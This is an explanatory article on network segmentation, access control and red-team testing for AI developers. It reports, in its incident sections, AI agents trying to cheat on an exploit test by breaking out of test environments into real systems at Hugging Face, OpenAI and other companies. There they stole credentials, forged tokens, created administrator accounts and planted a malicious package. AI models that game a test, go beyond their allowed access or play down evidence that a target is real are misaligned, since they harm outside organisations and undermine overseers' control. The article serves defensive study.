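# Network segregation, access control and red-team testing for AI systems

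## What is lateral movement, and why are AI systems exposed to it?

In computer security, lateral movement is an intruder's progress from the first machine or account they take over to others inside the same organisation. It matters for artificial intelligence because the machine an outsider can reach first rarely holds what they want. At an AI developer, that is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. An intruder who tricks an employee into installing malicious software controls a laptop, but the weights are normally several machines away. Each step towards them gives the defender a chance to block the intruder, or at least to notice.

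Some attackers don't need lateral movement because they have direct access, meaning they can reach the AI system without passing through other internal machines, for example through an exposed service or a stolen login. A thief with a customer's login to a commercial model can put questions to it at the customer's expense. In a study of how attackers might steal weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, also lists methods of imitating a model using its answers. Barriers between internal machines don't protect against either, but limits on who may log in and on the number of questions allowed per login can help.

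### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. It defines lateral movement as "techniques that adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network". Lateral movement is one of 15 tactics in the catalogue, which groups an intruder's actions by purpose, from early research on the victim to the final damage. About six of these tactics matter most in an attack on an AI developer, and an invented case shows how they fit together.

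Suppose an intruder wants the weights of an unreleased model and has taken over a researcher's laptop. The laptop is the foothold, the first machine or account an intruder controls. The next step is discovery, in which the intruder has to work out which servers the laptop talks to, who administers them and where the company keeps its models. The intruder then steals credentials. These include passwords and also tokens, which programs store so that a user doesn't have to log in again. A stolen token works without the password. A stolen web session can get past some forms of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone), because the real user has already supplied the proof.

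If the stolen account has few privileges, the intruder tries to gain more, ideally those of an administrator (the root account on most cluster machines). The intruder uses these privileges to move to the next machine. The final step is to carry out the objective, which is to copy the weights out of the organisation or to alter or destroy something.

Intruders don't always follow these stages in order. An intruder explores each new machine, collects any credentials stored there and moves to another, repeating the middle stages until they reach the target or the defenders intervene. An intruder who finds an administrator's token on the first laptop can skip a stage.

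MITRE lists nine techniques for lateral movement, only one of which exploits a software flaw in a service on the next machine. Most of the others use something that the organisation set up for its own use. Intruders log in through the remote-access services that staff use, take over sessions that staff have left open, or present stolen tokens. They send colleagues deceptive messages from a real internal account, or plant altered files in shared storage and wait for someone to open them. They also take over the tools that administrators use to install software on many machines at once. An intruder who uses legitimate credentials and the system's own tools may be harder to detect than one who brings new software.

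Prompt software updates help defenders but solve only a small part of the problem. Much more depends on what a valid login on a given machine can reach. Lateral movement can also extend beyond machines in the same building. Many companies link their office accounts to accounts at a cloud provider, so an intruder with the right login can move from one to the other and start managing rented machines.

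### The parts of an AI system

Seen from the network, an AI system is a set of computers with different jobs, and an intruder may want something different from each.

| Part | What happens there | What an intruder may want |
|---|---|---|
| Staff laptops | Researchers and engineers write code and log in to other systems | A foothold; stored passwords and tokens |
| Code repositories and build pipelines | Staff keep source code; automated programs test and install it | Secret training methods; a way to alter code that other machines will run |
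| Data-processing workers | Programs fetch, clean and convert data, some of it from outsiders | Altered training data; credentials for the data stores |
| Training cluster | Many linked machines compute the weights | The weights while they are in use; computing power |
| Weight storage | Finished and half-finished models sit as files | A copy of the weights, or a chance to swap in altered ones |
| Evaluation machines | Staff test models, often by letting them run code | Early use of an unreleased model; altered test results |
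| Inference servers | Models answer users' requests | The weights; users' data; use of the model without permission |
| Control plane | Software configures and schedules the other machines | Authority over everything above |

A cluster is a group of computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network so they can work on one job. It can have from a few nodes to tens of thousands. A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, and runs in its own isolated space on a host machine. A program that breaks out of that space ends up running on the host. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across a cluster. Its documentation page *Service Accounts* describes a service account as a non-human account that gives a program a distinct identity. Programs need these identities to fetch data or start jobs without a person typing a password. An intruder who takes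 over a program can usually act under its identity too.

The control plane deserves the most care because its systems configure and schedule other machines, and can therefore change their boundaries. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical cluster as four zones: the compute nodes, the storage, an access zone where users log in, and a management zone that holds the control plane. Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. Ordinary users never need to log in to the management servers, so a cluster's owner can put those servers behind extra checks, and many owners restrict the configuration systems to a still smaller group of administrators.

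The table lists weights in one row, but they are stored or used in several places. RAND counts five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal company use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each setting requires the weights or some working access to them, and a forgotten copy on a less secure server lets an attacker steal the weights even if the main copy is well protected.

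Most of the research has focused on copying, but alteration may be harder to notice. A model that behaves slightly differently after retraining may not raise questions as a missing file would. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a companion to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, describes intruders who leave behind poisoned training data or manipulated models to keep their access after the victim has restarted machines and changed passwords. It also warns that a business process can look fine after someone has changed it to suit an attacker.

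Credentials appear throughout the table because intruders use them to reach other systems, though they are seldom the final aim. Some machines that hold little important data are therefore still valuable to an intruder. MITRE added lateral movement to its AI catalogue only in October 2025, five years after the catalogue began. The entry lists model registries (the indexes of a company's trained models), researchers' notebooks and training pipelines as possible targets. It also lists AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account.

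### How AI systems differ from ordinary company systems

Much of this would be familiar to anyone who defends the network of a bank or a hospital. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, most of them well known to security specialists. Guo and colleagues note that machines in a cluster's access zone work much like ordinary company servers, so general security tools suit them. AI systems differ more from ordinary company networks deeper inside the system.

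AI systems are exposed partly because their developers run a great deal of code and data from strangers. A payroll server runs a few programs from known suppliers, whereas an AI pipeline takes in datasets and software written by outsiders. Some dataset formats can carry instructions that run on the machine that opens them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces an intrusion at the company, which hosts models and datasets for the public, to a malicious dataset on a data-processing worker. Models now also write code that the developer's machines run during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats this code as untrusted and requires stronger isolation for it. The company applies the same rule to software that an attacker could subvert through the model's outputs. An attacker can therefore gain a foothold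 deep inside the organisation without an employee making a mistake on a laptop.

Researchers' need for access also exposes AI systems to lateral movement. Researchers change their experiments constantly, and an access rule that suited last week's job may block this week's. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) says that researchers must have enough access to the underlying machines to be productive, and that exceptions to the controls are sometimes vital, provided that other safeguards make up for them. Some of the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, such as to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better tools may resolve part of this disagreement, because most work with a model does not require the ability to read the whole weight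 file. A researcher who runs experiments through a narrow interface can steal less, and so can anyone who steals the researcher's login.

The design of a cluster helps an intruder who is already inside. Training requires many nodes to read the same storage and exchange results quickly, and security checks slow this down. According to Guo and colleagues, most cluster file systems rely on the operating system of each connected node to enforce file permissions. A rogue machine that connects to such storage has complete control of the data in it. The fast links often let one node read and write another's memory directly, which can bypass the core of the operating system and the protections in it. Because the parts of a cluster trust one another, an intruder with root access on one compute node may also have it on every other system in the cluster, depending on how the owner has configured it.

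That guide is mainly about scientific supercomputers shared by unrelated research groups. A company that trains its own models has fewer unrelated users, but it needs the same kind of links and storage. It can also avoid some of the weakness. For example, the research storage that OpenAI described in 2024 keeps weights in a cloud service that checks each login itself. NIST evidently considers the general problem relevant to AI. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) tailor 60 of NIST's standard security controls to clusters and include AI model training among the uses they want to protect.

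The last difference is how much value one set of files holds. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The weights contain the result of that spending, and of the data and research that went into the model. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computers and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the weights may reveal. RAND puts the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. The thief can also use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

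OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that model weights are useful almost only while they are online, because users' requests have to reach the machines that hold them and researchers need them on the research cluster. A company therefore can't simply lock them in a vault, as it could most assets of this kind. Their size helps the defender somewhat, since the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes their theft easier to spot than the loss of an architecture that an engineer can memorize.

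### The three defences

Segmentation, also called segregation, means dividing a network into zones and permitting only listed traffic between them. *Network security fundamentals*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations to consider it for the interfaces administrators use to configure equipment as well as for ordinary traffic. Access control decides which people and programs may use what lies in each zone. Its guiding rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the rights its task needs. A red team is people or software authorised to attack an organisation to test its defences. These three defences depend on one another. A zone boundary gives little protection if an attacker can use a stolen login to take a permitted route through it, and red-team testing can show whether the boundary and the login rules work as intended. RAND's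 *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organisations that build or run AI, lists controls of all three kinds in every phase from design to operation.

AI developers also use "red teaming" to mean trying to make a model say forbidden things, such as instructions for building a weapon. A security red team tests the machines and accounts around the model, and succeeds if it reaches a target such as the weight storage. A model that refuses every harmful request may still be stored on a server that any employee can copy. OpenAI reported in 2024 that internal and external teams imitate attackers against its research environment, and that an outside security consultancy had tried to break in. RAND's five-level security scale for protecting weights first includes this kind of testing at the second level.

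The two activities overlap when a prompt typed into a model can make a computer take an action. RAND's attack routes include prompts that make the server run an attacker's code. They exclude prompts that don't cause code to run, because those are less likely to be part of a theft. An attacker who runs code through a chatbot has a foothold on the server, and the machines behind the chatbot are the next thing to test.

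## How have attackers reached AI systems in practice?

Companies rarely publish detailed accounts of intrusions into their AI systems. The fullest so far describes how an intruder entered Hugging Face's production network in July 2026 through a machine that processes datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intruder was a group of OpenAI models that had left a test environment. Both companies investigated, so the evidence comes from both the attacker's side and the victim's. Akamai, a security vendor, calls this unusual for the industry in *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*.

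The models were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test OpenAI had given them that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

### From a dataset to the internal network

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) sets out the sequence of about 17,600 intruder actions that the company recovered, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The timeline's summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), separates an early stage on other parties' machines from the intrusion itself. The intruder spent 9 and 10 July mostly on preparation and scouting, then carried out 7,677 actions, 44% of the total, on Saturday 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's digest, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.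 Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. These failures did little to hinder the agents, which kept trying other routes.

The first boundary was between the datasets users upload and the workers that process them. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that they let it publish on the platform, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The next day an agent published a dataset that made a worker return its own local files. Agents then used a second flaw to run code on what were eventually 41 workers.

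Hugging Face used a list of permitted web addresses to limit where a dataset could load its contents from. Elastic, a security vendor, notes that this list stopped the intruder's early attempts to reach cloud credentials through a worker. But the list did not cover files on the worker itself, which held production secrets, so an intruder who could only read files could still get secrets to use elsewhere. Hugging Face lacked isolation around the code that opens untrusted datasets and a way to keep valuable credentials out of that code's reach.

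The second boundary separated the worker from its node, the rented cloud machine on which it ran as a container. Each node has a metadata service, an internal address where programs on the node can fetch temporary cloud credentials. Hugging Face's containers could reach that address, so code in a worker could obtain the whole node's credentials. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked this access across the cluster only after the incident.

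One agent that used the node's credentials could read the records of its own node and container, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets. Least privilege seems to have worked as intended here. Another agent got further by requesting identity tokens and entering a container with more rights, from which it obtained root access to the node. The intruder could also start new containers with access to the host's files. Hugging Face later tightened its admission control, the Kubernetes rules that can reject such containers before they start. The digest by noze describes footholds on eleven nodes, while OpenAI confirms root access on at least one.

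The intruder also reached a store of production secrets, which held 136 keys by Tailscale's count. Tailscale supplied Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects staff and machines to the internal network over the internet. In its post-mortem, the company asks why anyone could read long-lived keys there at all. Tailscale has an interest in the answer because it sells products that would replace such keys, but SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches a similar view. It concludes that the intruder relied mainly on exposed service credentials once able to run code.

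The secrets within reach included a signing key that Hugging Face's systems used to issue identity tokens. A stolen token soon expires, but whoever holds the signing key can keep making valid tokens until the owner replaces the key. An agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The systems lacked a control separating the key from the programs whose tokens it signs.

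Hugging Face ran several clusters, which could have confined a breach to one of them, but an access-management tool connected them. Late on 11 July, the intruder read the credential for a connector that the clusters shared. Because of a setup error, the connector's account belonged to a group with full administrator rights. An agent used the account to list about 54 destinations that the access-management tool could reach.

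The sources differ on what followed. noze describes administrator access across several internal clusters, while OpenAI's report confirms only administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged container in another. Either way, dividing the machines into clusters protected them less than it should have, because one badly configured account had access across clusters. OpenAI calculates that the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code on a single worker to having administrative and host-level access in multiple clusters.

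The VPN was the last internal boundary. One of the 136 keys was a reusable key for adding automated test machines to the network, and the intruder used it to enroll a compromised node and later an outside machine that it controlled. The sources disagree here too. noze reports that the intruder reached 181 enrolled devices, while Tailscale reports that the intruder enrolled 181 devices of its own. Nobody found a flaw in the VPN software; the network accepted a valid key from a machine that should not have had it.

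VPN access also let the agents past the network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code. They downloaded four private code repositories. With another stolen credential, they altered one repository and opened a draft change, which started an automated build. Nobody merged or released the change, but this could have been the most damaging step, because altered code can reach every machine that installs it.

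### What the intruder reached, and how Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. The intruder also read an internal database behind the dataset service, including records of users' searches, but did not write to it. Network logs rule out bulk copying. Hugging Face found no other affected customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages, and the software it publishes matched the expected versions.

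Controls are only part of the reason that list is short. The agents were trying to find test solutions and did little else. Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers who reconstructed the attack, told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud was a simulated run that changed nothing. An attacker with the same credentials but different aims could have tried to steal customers' private models or sabotage systems.

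According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the intrusion, but no one raised their priority or connected them in time. SANS, a security training organisation, says that each probe in the early scouting looked too minor to escalate. In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face credited the eventual discovery to a system that uses language models to search security data for related signals. The intruder's last recorded action came after the security team had cut its network access.

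By then the agents had been inside production for about two days, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the delay was partly due to weekend staffing.

Reconstructing the attack took further work because the agents had split up and encrypted much of their traffic. The traffic passed through ordinary public websites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, so the destinations gave little cause for suspicion. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later recovered using the agents' own encryption key. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights,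 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Hugging Face closed both dataset-processing flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and revoked the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, because the intruder might have taken them even if no log showed their use.

### Inside OpenAI's own network

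The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which is closer to the case that worries AI developers most. OpenAI says this was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, and reports no effect on customer data.

On 19 July, agents that had gained root access to one machine moved laterally through the connected environment and became administrators of a cloud cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, although OpenAI does not report that this happened.

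The agents also used stolen credentials with control-plane rights to set up new public entry points to the cloud network, so they did not have to get past its existing boundary. These entry points may have exposed a small part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

In a separate test that day, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had stolen and left in storage readable without a login. OpenAI had neither deleted the copied key nor revoked it, so the later agents were able to use it to create a new administrator credential for themselves. During the clean-up, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and started to rebuild the whole cluster.

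OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported unusual scanning inside the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline and added restrictions. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, two days before Hugging Face's first recorded action. The tools had worked in both cases, but staff treated the alerts as a problem with a test rather than an intrusion.

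OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face late and partly by luck. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI has since begun to redesign its research network.

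### An open test network at Anthropic's partner

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. In six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

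All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the network was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other and neither had checked. The models did not have to break out of anything. Axios corrected its first report on this point in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

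In the incident that Anthropic considers most serious, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, it found the real company online and attacked it in four separate runs. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application, helped by credentials on a page that should not have been public. This model eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped. None of the three incidents required advanced techniques, because the models could exploit weak passwords and services that required no login.

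In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner held working credentials and could send data out, and the model used those credentials to go further into the company's infrastructure. This incident is the closest to the one at Hugging Face, because in both, a machine that opened material from strangers held credentials for something more valuable.

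Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It partly withdrew that description in a later assessment, where it judged that the models, Mythos 5 most of all, had played down considerable evidence that their targets were real. This matters more for training models than for building test networks. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

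The security lesson is therefore fairly narrow. Both companies relied on a boundary that nobody had verified, and a sentence in a prompt could not take its place. Anthropic says that testing every possible route to the internet before the exercises and watching the logs during them might have caught the error.

OpenAI, another Irregular client, reported that a misconfiguration at the firm had let models reach the public internet during similar exercises. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the Anthropic cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, which seems right, since one supplier's error can affect several developers. Anthropic now sets security requirements for outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case at the UK AI Security Institute in which testers had instead deliberately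 given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions.

### Services left open to the internet

Some intruders gain direct access to a machine because it requires no login. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from such a machine, which belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The machine ran a public code-testing application that required no authentication, and the agents obtained root access inside the customer's container.

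The agents got no further into Modal. A cloud provider's customers often share physical machines, so the isolation between customers is among the most important boundaries in rented AI infrastructure. Modal has said that its platform and its isolation held, and OpenAI also reported that the platform was not compromised. Forlini notes that Hugging Face amended its account to say the same. One case is weak evidence that such isolation is strong in general, particularly as the agents seem to have wanted a base to work from and may not have tried to reach Modal's other customers.

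An exposed machine can also let an attacker move laterally to other systems. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a case that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. An attacker entered through a public notebook server, which researchers use to write and run code in a browser. The attacker used two cloud credentials from that machine to get a login key from the victim's cloud secrets store, then used the key to reach a database and copy its contents. The attack took less than an hour. Sysdig believes that an AI agent directed everything after the initial entry. If so, this is a more ordinary threat than the July cases, because somebody seems to have deliberately set the agent on the victim.

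The table compares the cases for which the companies involved have published the most detail.

| Case | Route in | First boundary crossed | Credential used | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Malicious dataset | Untrusted data to processing worker | Node credentials, shared connector, signing key, VPN key | Security team cut network access |
| OpenAI research network | Models under test | Test environment to research machines | Stored secrets, forged administrator credential | Alert on 19 July; staff shut down the tests |
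| Company with the same name as a fictional target | Open connection from a test network | Internet to company systems | Application and infrastructure credentials | No control; Anthropic found it in a later review |
| Security company | Malicious public package | Package library to malware scanner | Credentials held by the scanner | PyPI removed the package, after the theft |
| Company with an exposed application | Open connection from a test network | Internet to application | Credentials on a public page | The model stopped by itself |
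| Modal's customer | Service with no login | Internet to customer's container | None needed | Modal reports that its isolation held |

In every case except that of Modal's customer, a credential let the intruder get further than the original flaw or unprotected entry point would have. noze likewise argues that Hugging Face's defences failed on identities rather than on code. That may be slightly overstated, since the intruder needed the two flaws in dataset processing to get in. But a flaw in one worker is a modest problem for a company if the worker holds no credentials that work elsewhere.

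### Intrusions that nobody reports

This list includes only intrusions that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, and the same reports show how easily intrusions can go unnoticed. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had detected the break-in. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts that turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic found that incident in August while gathering material for an outside review, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

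These cases are also unusually easy to reconstruct. A developer that tests a model generally records what the model did and the reasoning it wrote down, and Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the machine they had used as a base. Investigators of human break-ins seldom have either kind of record. The evidence is still incomplete. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes the published accounts as reconstructions from whatever the logging systems kept. Its contributors found two public repositories where the agents had stored 544 files, but these cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted more than four days.

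Most of the detail comes from the companies involved. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour. Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists, but noze points out that Hugging Face's timeline is still the victim's account.

The published cases are also a skewed sample. Nearly all of the intruders were models under test, looking for the answer to an exercise. Their activity was conspicuous, and they repeated steps that had already worked and left encryption keys behind. A state intelligence service trying to steal a model's weights would presumably take more care, and its victim would have commercial and perhaps legal reasons to say little. The published cases can show which boundaries fail and which credentials matter, but they can't be used to estimate how often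 someone tries to steal a model or how often the attempt succeeds.

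## How should a network that holds AI systems be divided?

In July 2026, intruding agents crossed internal network boundaries at both Hugging Face and OpenAI through accounts and services that several parts of the network shared. Besides dividing a network into zones, its owner therefore has to decide which machines may open connections to which others, block all other connections, and look for routes that join two zones through a third system.

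In an undivided, or flat, network, any machine can contact any other. Organisations often run a nearly flat network behind a strong outer firewall, a device or program that passes or blocks traffic according to a list of rules. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide, points out that once attackers breach this perimeter, nothing hinders their lateral movement from machine to machine. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* accordingly lists segmentation among the basic measures for protecting AI systems.

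### From a list of machines to a set of rules

Dividing a network starts with an inventory of its machines, accounts and programs. Rose and colleagues accept that a complete inventory may be impossible, partly because staff set up servers without telling anyone, and suggest building a way to identify new machines quickly. If a machine is missing from the inventory, strict access rules may later cut it off before anyone realizes it was doing something important.

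Next, the owner maps the traffic that each machine needs. Recording existing connections for a few weeks gives a first draft. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advises checking such a draft with the people who depend on the systems. A recording can miss a backup job that runs once a quarter, and it can include traffic that nobody needs or that comes from an intruder. Engineers used discovery tools on the example networks in NIST's *Architecture and Builds* to draft an initial policy and to check that the traffic they observed matched the rules. The *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), also makes discovery the first of its five phases for military networks.

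The owner can then put machines in the same zone if they do similar work, hold data of similar value and have similar exposure to outsiders. A data-processing worker and a training node need different zones, even if they sit in the same rack and run the same operating system, because the worker opens files from strangers and the training node holds model weights.

The starting point for traffic between zones is default deny, a rule that blocks every connection not explicitly permitted. OpenAI described such a rule in 2024 for traffic leaving its research clusters. The owner then adds exceptions for necessary connections one at a time. A good exception specifies the source, the destination, the service and which side may open the connection, and records who asked for it and why. Direction matters because most firewalls automatically let replies back through. If training nodes may open connections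 to the weight store but the store may open none, an intruder on the store can't use it to log in to a training node, but could still answer a request with an altered file.

After a trial, the owner enforces the rules and logs what they block. A training node that tries to contact an office laptop is either misconfigured or compromised. The owner can also use the logs to find and remove permitted flows that nobody uses any more. CISA describes the process as a cycle, which an organisation can run for one application or environment at a time.

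### Zero trust and microsegmentation

A boundary between zones does not control traffic inside them. Rose and colleagues call the area behind a checkpoint an implicit trust zone and compare it to the area past airport security, where everyone is treated as trusted. They argue for making this zone as small as possible.

This leads to zero trust, a design approach in which a machine or account gets no access merely because it is inside the organisation's network. In the NIST model, a request goes to an enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of a database. The enforcement point passes the details to a decision point, which compares them with the organisation's policy. The details can include who or what made the request, which device it came from and whether that device has its security updates. If the policy allows the request, the enforcement point opens only that connection, and can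 close it later if something changes.

Microsegmentation divides a network down to the single machine or program, so that even machines and programs in the same zone are separated from each other. In CISA's example, a traditional network puts all of a data centre's servers in one segment, where any compromised machine in the organisation might reach them. With microsegmentation, each server can communicate only with the servers it needs. *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026), from the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, describes the aim as reducing unnecessary reachability.

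Larger zones are still useful. CISA treats microsegments as subdivisions of them, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of old and new designs indefinitely. A broad boundary also provides a second barrier if someone makes a mistake in one of the many small rules.

Zero trust also has weaknesses. The decision point becomes part of the control plane, and an intruder who takes it over can approve their own connections. If the decision point fails, work may stop across the organisation. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder with valid credentials may still reach whatever the stolen account is allowed to use. Even if microsegmentation keeps a researcher's stolen login away from the payroll system, the intruder can still use it to reach the models the researcher works on.

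### Where to enforce the rules

An intruder who controls the device or program that enforces a rule can usually bypass the rule. The common options for enforcing rules differ mainly in how close they are to the machine they protect.

| Enforcement point | What it blocks | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Subnets and firewalls | Unlisted traffic between groups of machines | Movement between neighbours in the same group |
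| Host firewall | Unlisted connections to or from one machine | An intruder with administrator rights there, who can switch it off |
| Cluster network policy | Unlisted connections between containers | An intruder with root access to the node, or with the right to change policies |
| Mutual authentication between services | Requests from programs that cannot prove their identity | Requests from a permitted program that an intruder controls |
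| Virtual machines | Direct contact between programs on the same hardware | An attack on the software that separates them, or over a permitted connection |

A subnet is a range of network addresses, and firewalls can control traffic between subnets. A virtual local area network (VLAN) divides a network in a similar way through settings on shared switches. *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (Gambo and Almulhem, 2026) notes that VLANs don't control traffic between devices in the same VLAN, and that reconfiguring them is slow and prone to error. CISA adds that network devices may have little information about which user or program sent the traffic.

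A host firewall runs on the machine itself, so it can block traffic between machines on the same part of the network. It works best if both ends of a connection have one, because an intruder who disables the firewall on a laptop still has to get past the one on the server. However, the software has to be maintained on every machine, and CISA warns that some appliances and older systems can't run it.

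Cluster network policies do the same job for containers. Kubernetes lets containers contact one another unless the owner adds a policy, and the policy has no effect if the cluster's networking software doesn't support it. Someone therefore has to try a forbidden connection to confirm that the policy works. These policies would also have been weak protection once the intruder at Hugging Face had root access to a node, because each node enforces the policies for its own containers.

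With mutual authentication, two programs prove their identities to each other before they exchange data. Each presents a workload identity, a credential issued to a running program. NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Application* (2023) describes this as a shift from rules based on network location to rules based on identity, but keeps both kinds of rule. Using both seems right for an AI cluster, because an attacker would then need a valid credential and access from a permitted location.

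A virtual machine acts like a separate computer with its own operating system but shares hardware with other virtual machines. The hypervisor, the software that keeps them apart, can also filter the traffic between them. Because a container shares the core of its host's operating system, a virtual machine is generally a stronger barrier and suits code that a model or a stranger has written.

Gambo and Almulhem describe writing the rules by network address, by group or by label. Addresses work poorly in a cluster where containers start and stop all day and get a new address each time. A label rule such as "programs labelled *training* may read from storage labelled *checkpoints*" stays valid wherever the scheduler puts the program. But anyone who can change the labels can move a machine across the boundary, so the right to assign them needs as much protection as the firewall.

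None of these controls checks whether permitted traffic is harmful. The dataset that started the Hugging Face intrusion arrived by a route the worker was supposed to use. CISA recommends working out how an adversary could bypass each form of segmentation, and at least monitoring the routes that the owner can't block.

### A zone plan for an AI developer

A company that trains models and serves them to customers could divide its network into eight zones. The table lists the connections each zone may open, and the network blocks all others by default.

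| Zone | What it holds | Connections it may open | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Laptops, email | The internet; a login gateway to development | Staff receive hostile messages here, so no weights should be one step away |
| Development | Code repositories, build machines | A store of approved packages; a service that accepts job requests | Researchers can start jobs without logging in to training machines |
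| Untrusted data and code | Workers that fetch and open outside files | Listed outside sources; a transfer store | An intruder will probably take over a worker at some point |
| Evaluation | Isolated machines where models under test run code | An interface to the model; a results store | The test needs the model's answers and never its weights |
| Training | Accelerators (chips that do the calculations) and their host machines | Screened data; signed code; weight storage | Training has no need of the internet or the office |
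| Weight storage | Finished models and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | None | Machines that need weights fetch them |
| Inference | Servers that run models | Weight storage, for the models they serve; a log store | Users' requests arrive through a gateway and can carry attacks |
| Control plane | Schedulers, configuration tools | Management interfaces in the other zones | It can change every boundary, so very little may reach it |

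To start a training run, a researcher logs in to the development zone through the gateway and submits code. A build machine tests the code and signs it so that other machines can verify where it came from and that nobody has changed it since. The researcher then sends a job request, and the scheduler assigns it to training nodes. Those nodes fetch the signed code, the screened data and the latest checkpoint, and later write a new checkpoint to storage. The researcher can follow the results through a log store. The researcher's laptop never connects to a training node or to the weights.

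*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed published design for an AI developer's network. It is a preliminary draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, written with advice from security staff at AI companies. It puts every system that needs direct access to protected weights in a Weight Enclave, a zone inside a network that has no outside connections. These systems include those used for training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively.

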